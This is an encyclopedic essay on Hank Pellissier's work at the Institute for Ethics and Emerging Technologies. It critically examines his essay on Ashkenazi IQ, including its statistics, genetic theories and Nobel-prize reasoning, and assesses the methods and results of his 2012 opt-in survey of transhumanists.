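# Hank Pellissier at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies: managing director and essayist

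## The institute and Pellissier's role in it

Hank Pellissier is a San Francisco writer and charity director who was twice managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a small American think tank concerned with the politics of human enhancement. His first term took up most of 2012, and his second ran from about May 2015 to April 2016. He also wrote for the institute's website, mainly about intelligence and the future of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence.

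Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and James Hughes, a bioethicist at Trinity College in Connecticut, founded the IEET. The institute's listing on Idealist, a directory of nonprofits, gives the founding year as 2004, though Hughes has also dated it to 2005. Both men already belonged to the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce had started in the late 1990s, and Hughes sat on its board. The association was a membership organisation with chapters in many countries, and it included transhumanists of all political views. It renamed itself Humanity+ in 2009.

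Hughes explained why the founders wanted a second organisation in a letter to supporters, published as *A New Focus for the IEET* (IEET, 2016). They planned a left-of-centre policy think tank that would work in tandem with the association. It would gather only those transhumanists who agreed that there should be governments, and that governments should be democratic and provide public goods, which avoided a recurring quarrel. They left "transhumanism" out of the name so that academics could engage with the subject without taking on the movement's stigma or feuds. While the association organised transhumanists, the institute published articles, held conferences and promoted the work of its "fellows" and "affiliate scholars", some of whom did not consider themselves transhumanists.

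The IEET set out to make the case for slowing ageing, extend legal rights to non-human persons, criticise how films and novels treat technology, reduce catastrophic risks, and study how brain technology might affect moral behaviour and spiritual life (the last under the name "Cyborg Buddha"). Hughes admitted in the same IEET letter that this agenda needed a budget of several million dollars. The institute was getting by on "a couple of tens of thousands of dollars a year", which explains much of what its managing director had to do.

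### The institute's politics

In a 2009 interview on the IEET website, Hughes defined transhumanism modestly, as the claim that it would be good if people were allowed to use technology to transcend the traditional limits of body and brain. This definition leaves open who should pay for the technology, who should decide whether it is fit for use, and what should happen to people who go without. A free-market libertarian can accept it, and most early transhumanists were libertarians.

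Hughes (2002) set out to fill that gap in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*. (The essay is dated December 2002 but describes a conference held in 2003, so the surviving text must be a revision.) On Hughes's account, twentieth-century politics had two axes, economic and cultural, and a person's position on the first was a poor predictor of their position on the second. Biotechnology was adding a third axis, which he called biopolitics, with transhumanists at one end and people who wanted to stop the new technologies at the other. Since this axis was largely independent of the first two, a transhumanist could just as well be a social democrat as a libertarian. Hughes called the social democratic combination "democratic transhumanism."

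Hughes then had to persuade the libertarians. He conceded that he lacked the best argument, a proof that social democracy makes people better off than a free market does, and remarked that "political convictions are largely a matter of faith". He argued instead from what transhumanists already believed and wanted. They mostly accepted that engineered organisms, self-copying machines or artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe, and no insurer can cover the accidental destruction of the biosphere, so governments have to work to prevent it. They also wanted the technologies to stay legal, and a frightened public will demand bans unless a credible regulator can show that a product is safe. Finally, they had no answer to the worry that rich parents would buy healthier and cleverer children, so Hughes proposed covering genetic choice and enhancement under a national health insurance scheme.

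Hughes wanted regulation to protect patients, but he was also offering his fellow transhumanists a bargain in which they would accept oversight and public financing in return for public consent. He had little sympathy with regulators who would delay a technology out of general unease.

By 2009 Hughes and his allies had dropped "democratic transhumanism" for "technoprogressive", a word he thought more elegant. It was also roomier, since a person can be a technoprogressive without being a transhumanist. The definition in IEET's *Technoprogressive Ideology* is conditional: technology can free people when democratic institutions regulate it openly for safety and efficacy, and when everyone then has fair access to it. This comes apart into three commitments, each definite enough to hold a piece of writing up against:

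1. Accountable public institutions set the rules for a new technology, and do not leave them to the market or to the inventors.
2. Somebody independent of the seller shows that the technology is safe before people use it.
3. Everyone can have it, with public money covering those who could not otherwise afford it.

An author who never mentions one of these should not be counted the same as an author who contradicts it. Silence is weak evidence of disagreement, particularly at this institute. Hughes wrote in the 2016 IEET letter that the institute had expected little of the people whose work it promoted.

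The second commitment is also less cautious than it may sound. In November 2014 Hughes met French and British allies at a conference in Paris and drafted the Technoprogressive Declaration, whose text appears in IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015). The drafters wanted well-regulated technology and universal access to it, and asked for a guaranteed income, government research into ageing and an alliance with movements for workers, disabled people and reproductive rights. They also rejected any distinction between therapy and enhancement, and called for changes to the regulation of drugs and devices "to speed their approval". Complaining that regulators are too slow is therefore consistent with technoprogressivism, but claiming that nobody needs to check new technology is not.

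### Pellissier and the job

In the 1980s and 1990s, Pellissier was a performance artist and slam poet in San Francisco under the name Hank Hyena, which he also used for journalism in *Salon* and on the website SFGate. In 2010, he wrote the "Local Intelligence" column for the San Francisco edition of the *New York Times* under his own name. His degrees are in history and the humanities, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile, *Hank Pellissier*. He wrote futurist pieces for *h+ Magazine*, and the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *Hank Pellissier, MA*, says he also lectured on "Global Transhumanism" at a Harvard summit and co-wrote an "Extropist Manifesto", whose title recalls the Extropians, California's libertarian transhumanists.

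Mike Treder, then the IEET's managing director, recruited Pellissier as a contributor around the end of 2010. His first controversy came in February 2011, when he and Pearce published an essay asking whether women-only leadership would prevent war. Pellissier (2012) recalled in *My Favorite H+ Philosophers* that the essay drew 161 comments, "mostly vicious", before the thread was closed to prevent further abuse.

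Hughes seems to have seen this as a qualification. In *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, Hughes (2011) announced on 16 December that Treder was stepping down after three years and that Pellissier would replace him. Bostrom was giving up the chair of the board at the same time. Hughes praised Pellissier for bringing in the most hits on articles and "pages and pages of comments", and hoped he would help the institute grow by raising money, building a more international network and organising meetings.

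In the same announcement, Pellissier said he would raise funds, manage the website and publish the scholars' articles, but his main concern would be conferences. The first, "The Moral Brain", was to be held at New York University from 30 March to 1 April 2012. He hoped to follow it with events on Cyborg Buddha, on technology and secularisation, and on enhancing the intelligence of animals. Each depended on money the institute did not yet have, and he closed by asking readers for donations. The New York conference took place with the IEET as a co-sponsor, and brought together neuroscientists who study morality and philosophers debating whether people should try to improve it.

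The website must have taken much of the rest of his time. In September 2012 Pellissier wrote that as blog editor he would publish 1,000 articles that year, nearly three a day, and complained that readership was still flat. Even if many were reprints, he is unlikely to have edited them closely while also raising money and planning conferences. He also edited the site that published his own essays. Readers can't assume that an IEET article from 2012, by him or anyone else, went through the review that an academic journal or a large think tank would give it.

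### Two terms

Pellissier signed that September essay as both managing director and affiliate scholar. Some accounts say he handed over the directorship in early October 2012, but in a notice of 20 October the IEET still called him "the present Managing Director" and expected the change to happen gradually over the next few weeks. His successor was Kris Notaro, a long-time contributor who was starting a graduate course in philosophy. Unlike Pellissier, who lived on the other side of the country, Notaro lived in Connecticut and could meet Hughes regularly. Pellissier was to compile and raise money for an anthology on African futures, and to develop his own blog, Transhumanity.net.

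Short biographies of Pellissier usually mention only one term as managing director, in 2012. But in The Ritz Herald's *Interview With Steven Umbrello* (2021), Umbrello, the institute's managing director today, recalled writing in 2015 to "the then Managing Director Hank Pellissier", who read some of his work and took him on as assistant managing director. The biographies made his remark look like a slip of memory.

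Umbrello's memory agrees with two IEET notices, which leaves little doubt that Pellissier served a second term as managing director. In September 2015, when Notaro became an affiliate scholar, the IEET (2015) noted that Notaro had been managing director "from 2012 to May of 2015". On 12 April 2016, the IEET (2016) told its members that Pellissier had resigned from the post and that Umbrello was taking over. No announcement marks the start of Pellissier's second term, so May 2015 is an inference from Notaro's departure. In the 2016 notice, the IEET thanked Pellissier for "years" of leadership, though his two terms together lasted a little under two years.

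Pellissier signed his essay arguing for a transhumanism with wider appeal on 16 September 2012, during his first term as managing director. The essay quotes results from his survey of transhumanists, so the survey also belongs to that term. His essay on Ashkenazi IQ is less clearly tied to his time in office. An undated Lifeboat Foundation biography calls him managing director and lists a book of his on the subject, but the biography could have been written during either term.

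### Between the terms

While Notaro ran the institute, Pellissier remained an affiliate scholar, founded the Brighter Brains Institute, and began a series of conferences called Transhuman Visions in the San Francisco Bay Area. The IEET was the lead sponsor of at least two events he produced in 2014, both at the Veterans' Hall in Piedmont, a small city next to Oakland.

The first conference, on 5 April, was about the future of love, sex, marriage and beauty. In *Eros Evolving Conference*, Pellissier (2014) promised twelve hours with fifteen speakers, including himself, who ranged "from sex educators to neurologists, from polyamorists to atheist authors". IEET members got a discount on tickets, which cost $20 to $30 according to The Kurzweil Library's *Eros Evolving*.

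The second, on 14 June, dealt with existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Pellissier organised it with Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher on the subject. The announcement, *Global Existential Risks and Radical Futures Conference*, argued that the conference was needed because research had flourished from 2000 to 2008 and then run out of new ideas, while the dangers kept growing. One of its complaints was that there was still no theory of "friendly AI", then the term for advanced AI designed to act in humanity's interest. It argued that the field first needed to agree on how the various risks fitted together, and that informal talk at conferences was a way to do this.

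The IEET publicised the event and paid the airfare of the keynote speaker, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who was also an IEET fellow. Pellissier (2014), in *Global Catastrophic Risk conference*, reported that Baum ranked nuclear war as the most pressing threat. Pellissier's report included unfriendly AI in a long list with pandemics, asteroids and climate change. The novelist David Brin spoke over Skype in praise of democracy. In his own talk, Pellissier called for a "radical future" without poverty, a theme that would lead him into charity work.

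That November he signed the Technoprogressive Declaration. He is listed under the Brighter Brains Institute, while Notaro signed as the IEET's managing director. Hughes had invited people to co-sign after the Paris meeting, so Pellissier's signature shows that he endorsed the statement, but there is no sign that he helped write it. The signature is the clearest evidence that he shared the IEET's three commitments, but it doesn't show what he had in mind when he wrote the survey and the September essay two years earlier.

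## The essay on why Ashkenazi Jews score high on IQ tests

Pellissier published both versions of his essay on Ashkenazi IQ when he was not the IEET's managing director. *Why is the IQ of Ashkenazi Jews so high?* (Pellissier, 2011) appeared on 19 July 2011, five months before the IEET named him to the post, and offered eight explanations. *Why is the IQ of Ashkenazi Jews so High?* (Pellissier, 2013) appeared on 20 June 2013, when he was an affiliate scholar, and offered twenty. The IEET ranked the longer version 19th by page views among the more than 600 articles it published that year.

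Ashkenazi Jews are Jews whose ancestors lived in medieval Germany and later across Eastern Europe. They make up about 80% of Jews today. Pellissier took it as settled that they score well above average on IQ tests, and asked why. He credited a mix of genes, history and habits, and ended both versions of the essay by urging everyone else to copy the habits. In the 2013 version he referred readers to "later chapters of this book" titled "Early Years" and "School Years". The book is probably his *Brighter Brains*, a guide to what raises and lowers IQ, which would explain why the essay ends with advice to parents.

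### The size of the gap

Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, at 15. Pellissier quoted four estimates of the Ashkenazi average. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Richard Lynn put it at 108 to 115 and 107.5 respectively. Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, gave a range of 107 to 115 in *Jewish Genius* (Commentary, 2007) and thought 110 a plausible compromise. *Natural History of Ashkenazi Intelligence* (Cochran, Hardy and Harpending, 2005) gave the highest estimate, 112 to 115. Based on these figures, Pellissier called "Ashkenazi cognitive specialness" "irrefutably true" and added that anyone who couldn't follow the data must have an IQ of around 85. In 2013 he removed the insult about readers' IQs but kept the claim about Ashkenazi intelligence.

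Lynn was much less sure. In *How Jews Became Smart*, the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson quotes Lynn's complaint that nearly all the studies had tiny or unrepresentative samples. Lynn doubted that anyone could conclude anything about American Jews except that their *verbal* intelligence was about 107.5. Pellissier reported this verbal score as an average IQ, but Jewish samples usually do worse on visual puzzles than on verbal ones, which lowers their overall score. In the one study of American Jews that Lynn considered representative, they scored 109.7 in mathematics and 91.3 in visual reasoning.

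Most of the studies Ferguson reviewed show an Ashkenazi advantage, and he settled on 5 to 10 points as a reasonable estimate. Later data are consistent with this. In *Problems with a Causal Interpretation of Polygenic Score Differences*, Freese, Domingue and colleagues (2019) reported that Jewish members of a long-running study of Wisconsin high-school graduates averaged about 110 among those with genetic data, and about 107 in a wider group. Pellissier was probably right that there is a gap to explain, but it is smaller and less certain than he claimed.

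In 2013 he assumed an average IQ of 117, which he took from *From Chance to Choice*, a book on the ethics of genetic intervention. This is higher than all four estimates he had just quoted. It also conflicts with Murray's estimate, in the same passage, that Jews are about six times as likely as everyone else to score 140 or more.

When scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, a small change in a group's average greatly changes how many of its members pass a high cut-off. A score of 140 is 2.67 standard deviations above the average in a group that averages 100, but only 1.53 above it in a group that averages 117.

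| Average IQ of the group | Standard deviations from the average to 140 | Share scoring 140 or more | Compared with an average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.67 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 107.5 | 2.17 | 1.5% | 4 times |
| 110 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 6 times |
| 117 | 1.53 | 6.3% | 16 times |

Murray got a figure of six because he assumed an average of 110. Pellissier's average of 117 gives sixteen. Murray's figure is therefore well under half of what Pellissier's shifted curve implies, yet Pellissier cited it as a sign that there might be more Ashkenazim at the very top than the curve implied.

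No one had counted these people, either. Murray calculated the figure of six from his assumed average. Cochran and colleagues did the same calculation and got 23 per thousand for Ashkenazim against 4 per thousand for northern Europeans. Both calculations started with an "if", but Pellissier dropped it and cited both, which makes one calculation look like two findings. His one actual count was from 1954, when a psychologist found that 24 of the 28 New York public-school pupils with IQs of 170 or more were Jewish. But neither he nor Murray gave the proportion of the city's pupils who were Jewish, which is needed to turn the count into a rate.

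### The explanations

Pellissier's explanations fall roughly into four kinds: genetic selection, occupation, schooling and culture. Some of those he added in 2013 came from professors who had emailed him, and others from commenters he knew only by screen name. One commenter thought kindly rabbis had been "Einsteins of Empathy".

Pellissier's main occupational explanation was that European authorities barred Jews from farming between about 800 and 1700, so Jews went into trade and moneylending, which took more calculation. He argued that those who couldn't manage it drifted away from Judaism, while the best merchants raised the largest families.

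The schooling explanation starts in 64 CE, when the high priest Joshua ben Gamla ordered schools for all boys from about the age of six. Pellissier argued that poorer and slower families could not meet this demand and left the faith, cutting the Jewish population from 4.5 million to 1.2 million. Murray's Commentary article, which Pellissier quoted repeatedly, lists other causes: the deaths of about a million Jews in revolts against Rome, forced conversions, and a general fall in the empire's population. Murray thought weaker readers tended to leave the faith, but he didn't attribute the whole loss to them.

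These two explanations also compete. Murray reports that the economists Maristella Botticini and Zvi Eckstein found that Jews moved from farming into skilled urban work even where they could own land. If literacy drew them into the towns, the ban on farming explains much less. Pellissier included both among his twenty explanations, which he called "possibly all correct".

He also left out doubts that his own sources had raised. He argued that cleverer and richer Jews were better at escaping massacres, but Murray thought successful people could just as easily have been the first to die, since they were more visible and envied. Murray, like Cochran and colleagues, pointed out that the Roma had suffered centuries of persecution without a similar rise in scores. Pellissier also argued that rabbis had large, clever families while the Catholic Church lost the children of its brightest boys to celibacy.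 Cochran and colleagues doubted that breeding for religious scholarship could have had much effect, because professional rabbis were less than 1% of the population. They thought it more plausible that rich families had sought out good scholars as sons-in-law, but had no data to test it.

The cultural explanations include music, languages, supportive parents and chess. Pellissier noted that almost half of all chess grandmasters have been Ashkenazi, and said the game develops visual and strategic skills. But Ashkenazi scores are weakest on visual puzzles, which is evidence against chess being an important cause. People may also take up chess because they are already good at that kind of thinking.

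### The genetic theory

Pellissier took the explanation he called "Sick Genius" from Cochran and colleagues. On their account, Ashkenazim between about 800 and 1600 rarely married outsiders and mostly worked in finance, trade and estate management. If cleverer people earned more in these jobs, and richer families had more surviving children, then average intelligence would have risen. Cochran and colleagues estimated how fast with a standard formula from animal breeding:

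R = h²S

Here S is how many IQ points the parents of the next generation average above their own generation, h² is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited genetic differences, and R is the gain in one generation. Cochran and colleagues supposed that the richest tenth had twice as many surviving children as everyone else, and that income and IQ had a correlation of 0.4, about the level in the United States today. Parents would then average about one IQ point above the rest. With a heritability of 0.8, the population would gain 0.8 points per generation, or 16 points in 500 years.

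This shows that selection could have worked fast enough, but not that it happened. A heritability of 0.5, which Cochran and colleagues also considered possible, lowers the gain to 10 points. The correlation is a bigger problem because it comes from a modern economy. Ferguson objected that medieval fortunes depended on capital, connections and patrons, and he found no evidence that business success required more than average intelligence.

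Cochran and colleagues also cited inherited diseases as evidence. Ashkenazim have high rates of several disorders, such as Tay-Sachs and Gaucher's disease, which usually appear only in people with two copies of a faulty gene. Cochran and colleagues proposed that a single copy boosts intelligence, so selection made these genes common despite the harm. Most geneticists instead favor a population bottleneck, in which a group shrinks to a few people and any rare genes they happen to carry become common among their descendants. Cochran and colleagues replied that there was no evidence of any bottleneck.

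Ancient DNA has since provided some evidence of when disease variants became common among Ashkenazim. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* covers 33 people from a 14th-century cemetery in Erfurt, whose community had apparently already gone through the population collapse that shaped modern Ashkenazim. Eight of them carried disease variants that affect Ashkenazim today. In *Genomes from a medieval mass burial*, Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2022) sequenced six people from a well in Norwich, probably victims of an antisemitic massacre in 1190. The disease variants in their DNA fitted modern Ashkenazi frequencies far better than general European ones. Selection may still have played some part, but if the variants were already this common by 1190, it had less than half the eight centuries Cochran and colleagues allowed for it.

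The claim that these genes raise intelligence has even less evidence to support it. In 2013 Pellissier cited an average IQ of 121 among Ashkenazim with torsion dystonia, a movement disorder. Ferguson traced an average of 121 to a study of just 14 patients, whose siblings scored 119 although each had only a 50% chance of carrying the gene. A later study of 68 patients found almost identical average IQs for Jews and non-Jews, 104.9 and 104.6. The Jerusalem clinic that had reported many scientists and engineers among its Gaucher's disease patients also compared carriers with siblings who lacked the gene, and both groups scored high.

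Ferguson admitted that he had no expertise in genetics or psychology, and he posted his paper online after a journal rejected it. A critic who identified himself as one of the three researchers who proposed the theory replied that the known disease genes were only the "tip of the iceberg" and that many undiscovered genes accounted for most of the effect. Cochran told Pellissier much the same in an interview for the 2013 version. This makes the theory harder to refute, but it removes the part that researchers could most easily test. Ferguson quotes Pinker as saying that the theory "meets the standards of a good scientific theory" but was tentative and might prove mistaken. Pellissier cited Pinker only on the size of the gap.

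Researchers have since looked for the undiscovered genes with polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. In 2019 one group reported that 53 Jewish members of the Wisconsin study had higher polygenic scores for education than their non-Jewish peers, and took this as evidence of a genetic cause. Freese and colleagues showed that the difference was implausibly large. The Jewish members had a higher average polygenic score than even the non-Jewish members in the top 1% on the cognitive test, so they should have routinely tested at genius level, but they averaged about 110. The polygenic scores mostly reflected differences in ancestry. Most of the Jewish members had also gone to two of the more than 400 high schools in the study, and their non-Jewish schoolmates were unusually likely to go to college too.

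Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk*, conclude that current polygenic scores cannot reliably separate real genetic differences between groups from statistical artefacts. The same scores also cannot show that there is no genetic difference. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, dismiss the theory as a "just-so story" and consider cultural norms about education a more plausible explanation, though they offer no new test of either.

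Some evidence suggests that upbringing can shift a gap of this size. Ferguson describes an Israeli study in which children of European background outscored those of Middle Eastern and North African background by about 14 points. Among children whose parents had also been born in Israel, the gap was about 8 points. But Cochran and colleagues cite a survey from the 1920s in which Jewish pupils outscored their schoolmates at three London schools, one prosperous, one poor and one very poor, so money alone can't explain the gap, though family culture still might.

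### A world of Nobel laureates

Pellissier found the Nobel Prize figures the most amazing. By his count, Ashkenazim had won 29% of the prizes since 1950 while making up 0.25% of humanity, a ratio he gave as 117. He credited the full 29% to Ashkenazim, although in 2013 he also listed ten Sephardi laureates. He then asked whether an entirely Ashkenazi world would have 117 times as many people of Nobel calibre and 117 times as many "spectacular achievements" a year. "INSTANT SINGULARITY!" he wrote, "Without any help from AI", which is the only mention of AI in either version of the essay. The Singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast to foresee.

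The Nobel committees award roughly the same number of prizes each year, however many people deserve one, so a group that wins 29% of them can increase its share at most about 3.4 times, to 100%. If everyone on Earth belonged to the group, its share of the prizes would equal its share of the population, and the ratio of the two shares would be 1 instead of 117.

Pellissier wrote about people of Nobel *calibre*, however, and there is no fixed number of those. To get 117 times as many, he had to assume that winning the prize means meeting a fixed standard, which the same fraction of Ashkenazim would meet anywhere. But a winner has to outdo the other scientists of the day, and usually needs a good university, a laboratory and decades of paid research. Most people alive since 1950 have had none of these. The ratio is much smaller within a single country. Cochran and colleagues report that Jews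 made up about 3% of Americans in the 20th century and won 27% of American Nobel science prizes, a ratio of 9.

Patricia Williams and Robert Pollack of Columbia University made a similar objection to Murray in a letter quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Jewish Genius Revisited* (2007). Women are about half of humanity but had won fewer than 5% of Nobel Prizes. By Pellissier's method, an all-female world would have at most a tenth as many Nobel-calibre minds as the real one. This is absurd, because prize counts depend heavily on who gets the chance to compete.

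Murray's own history in Commentary supports the same conclusion. He counted "significant figures" in the arts and sciences, people who appear in at least half of the major histories of their field. He found seven Jews among them from 1200 to 1800 and 114 from 1910 to 1950. Genes don't change that quickly, but European countries had lifted their legal restrictions on Jews in the meantime.

Even with 117 times as many brilliant scientists, many would duplicate one another's discoveries. They would also be no cleverer than today's best, so they would not be the greater-than-human intelligence that a Singularity requires.

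### What everyone can copy

Pellissier wrote that the "environmental" explanations intrigued him most because they were "accessible to all humanity". He asked why parents didn't play chess with their children instead of handing them violent video games, or listen to them play classical music instead of sending them to get concussions at football. He also wanted excellent schools and more foreign languages, and in 2013 he added a dietary code. These proposals are strikingly low-tech for an essay on a transhumanist website, with no drugs, implants or genetic engineering.

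The essay partly meets the technoprogressive commitment to universal access. People don't need to be Jewish to follow its advice, and some of it, such as buying a chess set, is cheap. But excellent schools are expensive, and Pellissier didn't say who should pay for them. In the 2013 version he noted that American Jews earned about twice as much as other Americans and that wealth gives access to elite schools. A technoprogressive would be expected to ask for public money at this point, but Pellissier moved on to the next explanation without doing so.

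The comparison between ethnic groups hurts his case more than it helps. It meant ranking whole peoples by intelligence, and in 2013 it led him to use ugly language. Following a commenter, he used "untermensch", the Nazis' word for people they considered subhuman, as a heading for the idea that less intelligent Jews marry non-Jews.

The comparison also can't support his advice. Other families won't close the gap by playing chess if it is mostly genetic, and even if it is mostly cultural, the comparison doesn't show which habits matter, because Ashkenazim have differed from their neighbours in religion, work, schooling and family life. To find out whether chess or music lessons raise IQ, researchers would have to give them to some children and not others, and the children could come from any background.

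## The 2012 Terasem survey of transhumanists

In July 2012, during his first term as managing director, Pellissier ran a survey to find out who transhumanists were and what they wanted. Terasem Movement Inc., a transhumanist nonprofit founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, paid for it. Teresa Dal Santo, a research associate at the University of California, San Francisco, who specialised in research methods and statistics, set up the 49 questions on SurveyMonkey. The survey was open from 10 to 18 July and drew 818 respondents.

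Pellissier published the results on the IEET website in five parts. The first was about immortality, the second about what respondents would do with an extra century of life, the third about when they expected the Singularity, and the fourth about ways of extending life. In the fifth, *Transhumanists* (2012), he condensed 361 pages of data into a short list of percentages.

### Who answered

Pellissier found his respondents online, mostly through two well-connected transhumanists. David Orban announced the survey to his 2,798 Facebook friends, 3,480 Twitter followers and 5,732 Google+ followers, and Alex Lightman announced it to 5,000 Facebook friends and 3,500 subscribers. *h+ Magazine* made the survey its feature article on 12 July, and the IEET let Pellissier post an announcement. The response rate can't be calculated. Orban's and Lightman's audiences add up to about 20,500, but many people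 must have followed both men, and nobody counted the readers of the two websites.

Amara Angelica, the editor of the news site KurzweilAI.net, declined to post a link. Pellissier said she was concerned about privacy and the survey's methodology.

She had reason to worry about the method, because this was an opt-in survey, answered by whoever saw it and chose to reply. There is no list of all transhumanists from which Pellissier could have drawn a random sample. With 818 names drawn at random, his percentages would have been within about 3.4 points of the true ones 19 times out of 20, but that margin of error doesn't apply when respondents select themselves. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Immortality in Our Lifetime?*, subtitled "Selection Bias and Collective Delusion", had already made this criticism of an earlier poll of IEET readers, in which many of the younger ones expected to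 live for centuries. Some readers trusted the Terasem results far too much. One commenter, Brent Allsop, welcomed them as a "very powerful expert consensus" on how to live.

Some of the results would hold even if the sample were quite biased. Men made up 90.1% of respondents. If half of all transhumanists were women, men would have had to be nine times as likely as women to answer, which is hard to believe. Similar reasoning applies to the 85.4% who were white. Bias could more easily explain the age result. Pellissier, who was 60, was surprised that 55.2% of respondents were under 30 and yet already worried about death. But he had recruited on social networks, which in 2012 reached young people best. If only 30% of transhumanists were under 30, the young would have had to be just under three times as likely as their elders to answer, which is quite possible. Young people who never think about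 death also had little reason to complete a long questionnaire about immortality.

### What they wanted

Pellissier asked respondents how much each of 27 "inventions and ambitions" interested them. In his summary of 9 September, brain enhancement came first, with 85.1% "very much" interested. About a week later he posted the full table, with the number of people behind each percentage, in the comments under his essay on his favourite transhumanist philosophers. The figures in the table differ slightly from those in the summary.

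| Invention or ambition | "Very much" interested, summary | "Very much" interested, later table |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising health | 84.8% | 84.5% |
| Brain enhancement | 85.1% | 84.1% |
| Radical life extension | 80.4% | 78.8% |
| Artificial intelligence | not listed | 75.4% |
| Nanotechnology | not listed | 73.6% |
| Immortality | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| Ending oppressive governments | 68.4% | 72.1% |
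| Ending war | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| Ending poverty | not listed | 67.7% |
| Ending environmental destruction | 61.4% | 63.1% |
| Ending social inequality | 60.7% | 60.7% |

The later table is the better source because its percentages match its counts. It lists 641 people for health and 635 for brain enhancement, so the two were effectively tied. Pellissier didn't explain the biggest discrepancy, 3.7 points on oppressive governments, but it doesn't change the overall pattern.

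Artificial intelligence came fourth, ahead of immortality, with 570 of 756 people "very much" interested and another 18.0% interested "quite a bit". This is hard to interpret because people can be very interested in AI out of either desire or fear, whereas someone who is very interested in ending war presumably wants war to end.

In the first part of his results on the IEET site, Pellissier reported that 76.2% wanted to live forever. The true share among all 818 respondents may well be higher, because the question was "If you don't want immortality, what is your primary reason?" Wanting immortality was one of the possible answers, but those who wanted it had the most reason to skip the question, and only 667 people answered. As their reason for not wanting it, 8.1% chose boredom, 4.6% overpopulation and 3.7% the hope of an afterlife. Many of those who left comments wanted a life with no fixed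 limit that they could end when they chose. Pellissier had ticked "immortality" himself, but after reading the comments he decided that this was closer to his own view.

For the fourth part, *"MindFile-Uploaded-into-Cyborg" is our Favorite Life-Extending Option, claim 800+ Transhumanists* (2012), Pellissier asked people to rate ways of extending life. "Mindfiling" means recording a person's mind as data, in the hope of running it later in another body. Loading a mindfile into a cyborg was "very appealing" to 51.9%, and loading it into a fresh biological body to 46.9%. Freezing the whole body after death appealed to 21.5%, and freezing just the head to 11.8%. Pellissier concluded that support was shifting from freezing to mindfiling, but a single survey can't show a shift. The options also suited the sponsor, since Rothblatt had set up two mindfiling services, LifeNaut and CyBeRev. The list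 left out repairing the body one already has, which may have been mindfiling's strongest rival; people requested it in dozens of the 128 comments.

Pellissier also quickly drew lessons from the second part, *What Would Transhumanists Do With 100 Extra Years of Life?* (2012). Travel came first, with 80.3% "very likely" to do it, followed by reading and writing at 77.7%, helping other people at 62.3%, spending time with family at 46.7%, and seeking powerful positions at 23.5%. He inferred that an egalitarian society might suit transhumanists, and that the future should put helping others ahead of family life. But few people will tell a pollster that they crave power, and most of these respondents were young and unmarried, which may explain the low figure for family. It is also easier to say that one will help others than to do it. According to First Things' *New-Time Religion*, Pellissier complained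 angrily at a 2014 conference that he had asked fellow transhumanists to donate used mobile phones for Africa and received no responses.

### What they expected

For the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% of respondents predicted accelerating progress followed by the Singularity, and 25.8% predicted slow progress. Another 13.3% expected humans to spread through the solar system within a century, and 1.0% expected them to spread through the galaxy within 50 years. Only 3.7% predicted extinction within 100 years, including 0.9% who expected it within 50.

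Each respondent seems to have picked one future, so the 3.7% are those who thought extinction the *most likely* outcome. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 30% and the chance of a Singularity at 50% would have chosen the Singularity, as would many people who thought a Singularity might itself kill everyone. The low figure therefore doesn't show that respondents considered the danger small.

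The 56.5% also depends on the wording. When the institute polled its readers in 2009, "a technological singularity is certain to occur before the middle of this century" received about 6%. That statement is much stronger, since it includes certainty and an earlier deadline. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* warned that the polling software only compared each statement's support with that of the others, so the 6% is not a share of readers.

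### Was politics the exception?

Pellissier thought transhumanists were alike in almost everything except politics, where there was "absolutely no overwhelming majority". Of the respondents, 32.7% called themselves liberal, 27.4% libertarian, 16.9% socialist, 15.6% moderate and 4.2% Marxist.

No single political label reached a third of respondents, but education was just as evenly split: 27.6% had a graduate degree, 28.8% a bachelor's degree, and 27.0% some college without a degree. Pellissier could call the respondents "educated" only by combining the first two groups, which total 56.4%. He likewise called them "urbanites" by combining the 43.8% in large cities with the 36.7% in small ones. Combining liberals, socialists and Marxists gives a left-wing majority of 53.8%, almost as large as the educated majority and about twice the libertarian share.

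He also described "a wide schism between pro-government and anti-government camps", with libertarians and anarchists on one side and liberals, moderates and socialists on the other. The second camp was much larger, at 69.4% if it includes Marxists, even though this figure may also include some anarchists. The published results have no separate figure for anarchists, but several people wrote "anarchist" in the comments.

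The left-wing majority is less certain, because "liberal" means a supporter of free markets in much of Europe and not all respondents were American, as a few wrote their comments in Spanish. If one in eight of the liberals meant the word in the European sense, the left-wing share would fall just below half. Pellissier also found that respondents disagreed about where the world was heading. When asked about world government in 100 years, 41.8% expected a single one, 20.1% expected the abolition of government, and 15.5% expected thousands of small states.

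Hughes ran his own survey the following year, and more than 400 IEET readers took part. He published political labels only for the 48% who called themselves technoprogressive, perhaps 200 people. They could choose as many labels as they liked, and 69% chose at least one from the liberal and social democratic group, 64% from the "New Left" (such as Green, feminist or anti-racist), 34% from the radical left, and 14% from the libertarian right.

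The fall from 27.4% to 14% in a year doesn't show that libertarians had dwindled, because Hughes was counting people who read a left-of-centre institute's website and had accepted its label, which ought to lower the libertarian share. He also let people tick several boxes, which raises every share. Hughes was surprised to find any libertarians, because he and his allies had defined "technoprogressive" as a criticism of libertarian transhumanism. His questionnaire was better than Pellissier's in one respect, because it separated "US-style liberal" (22%) from "European Liberal" (8%).

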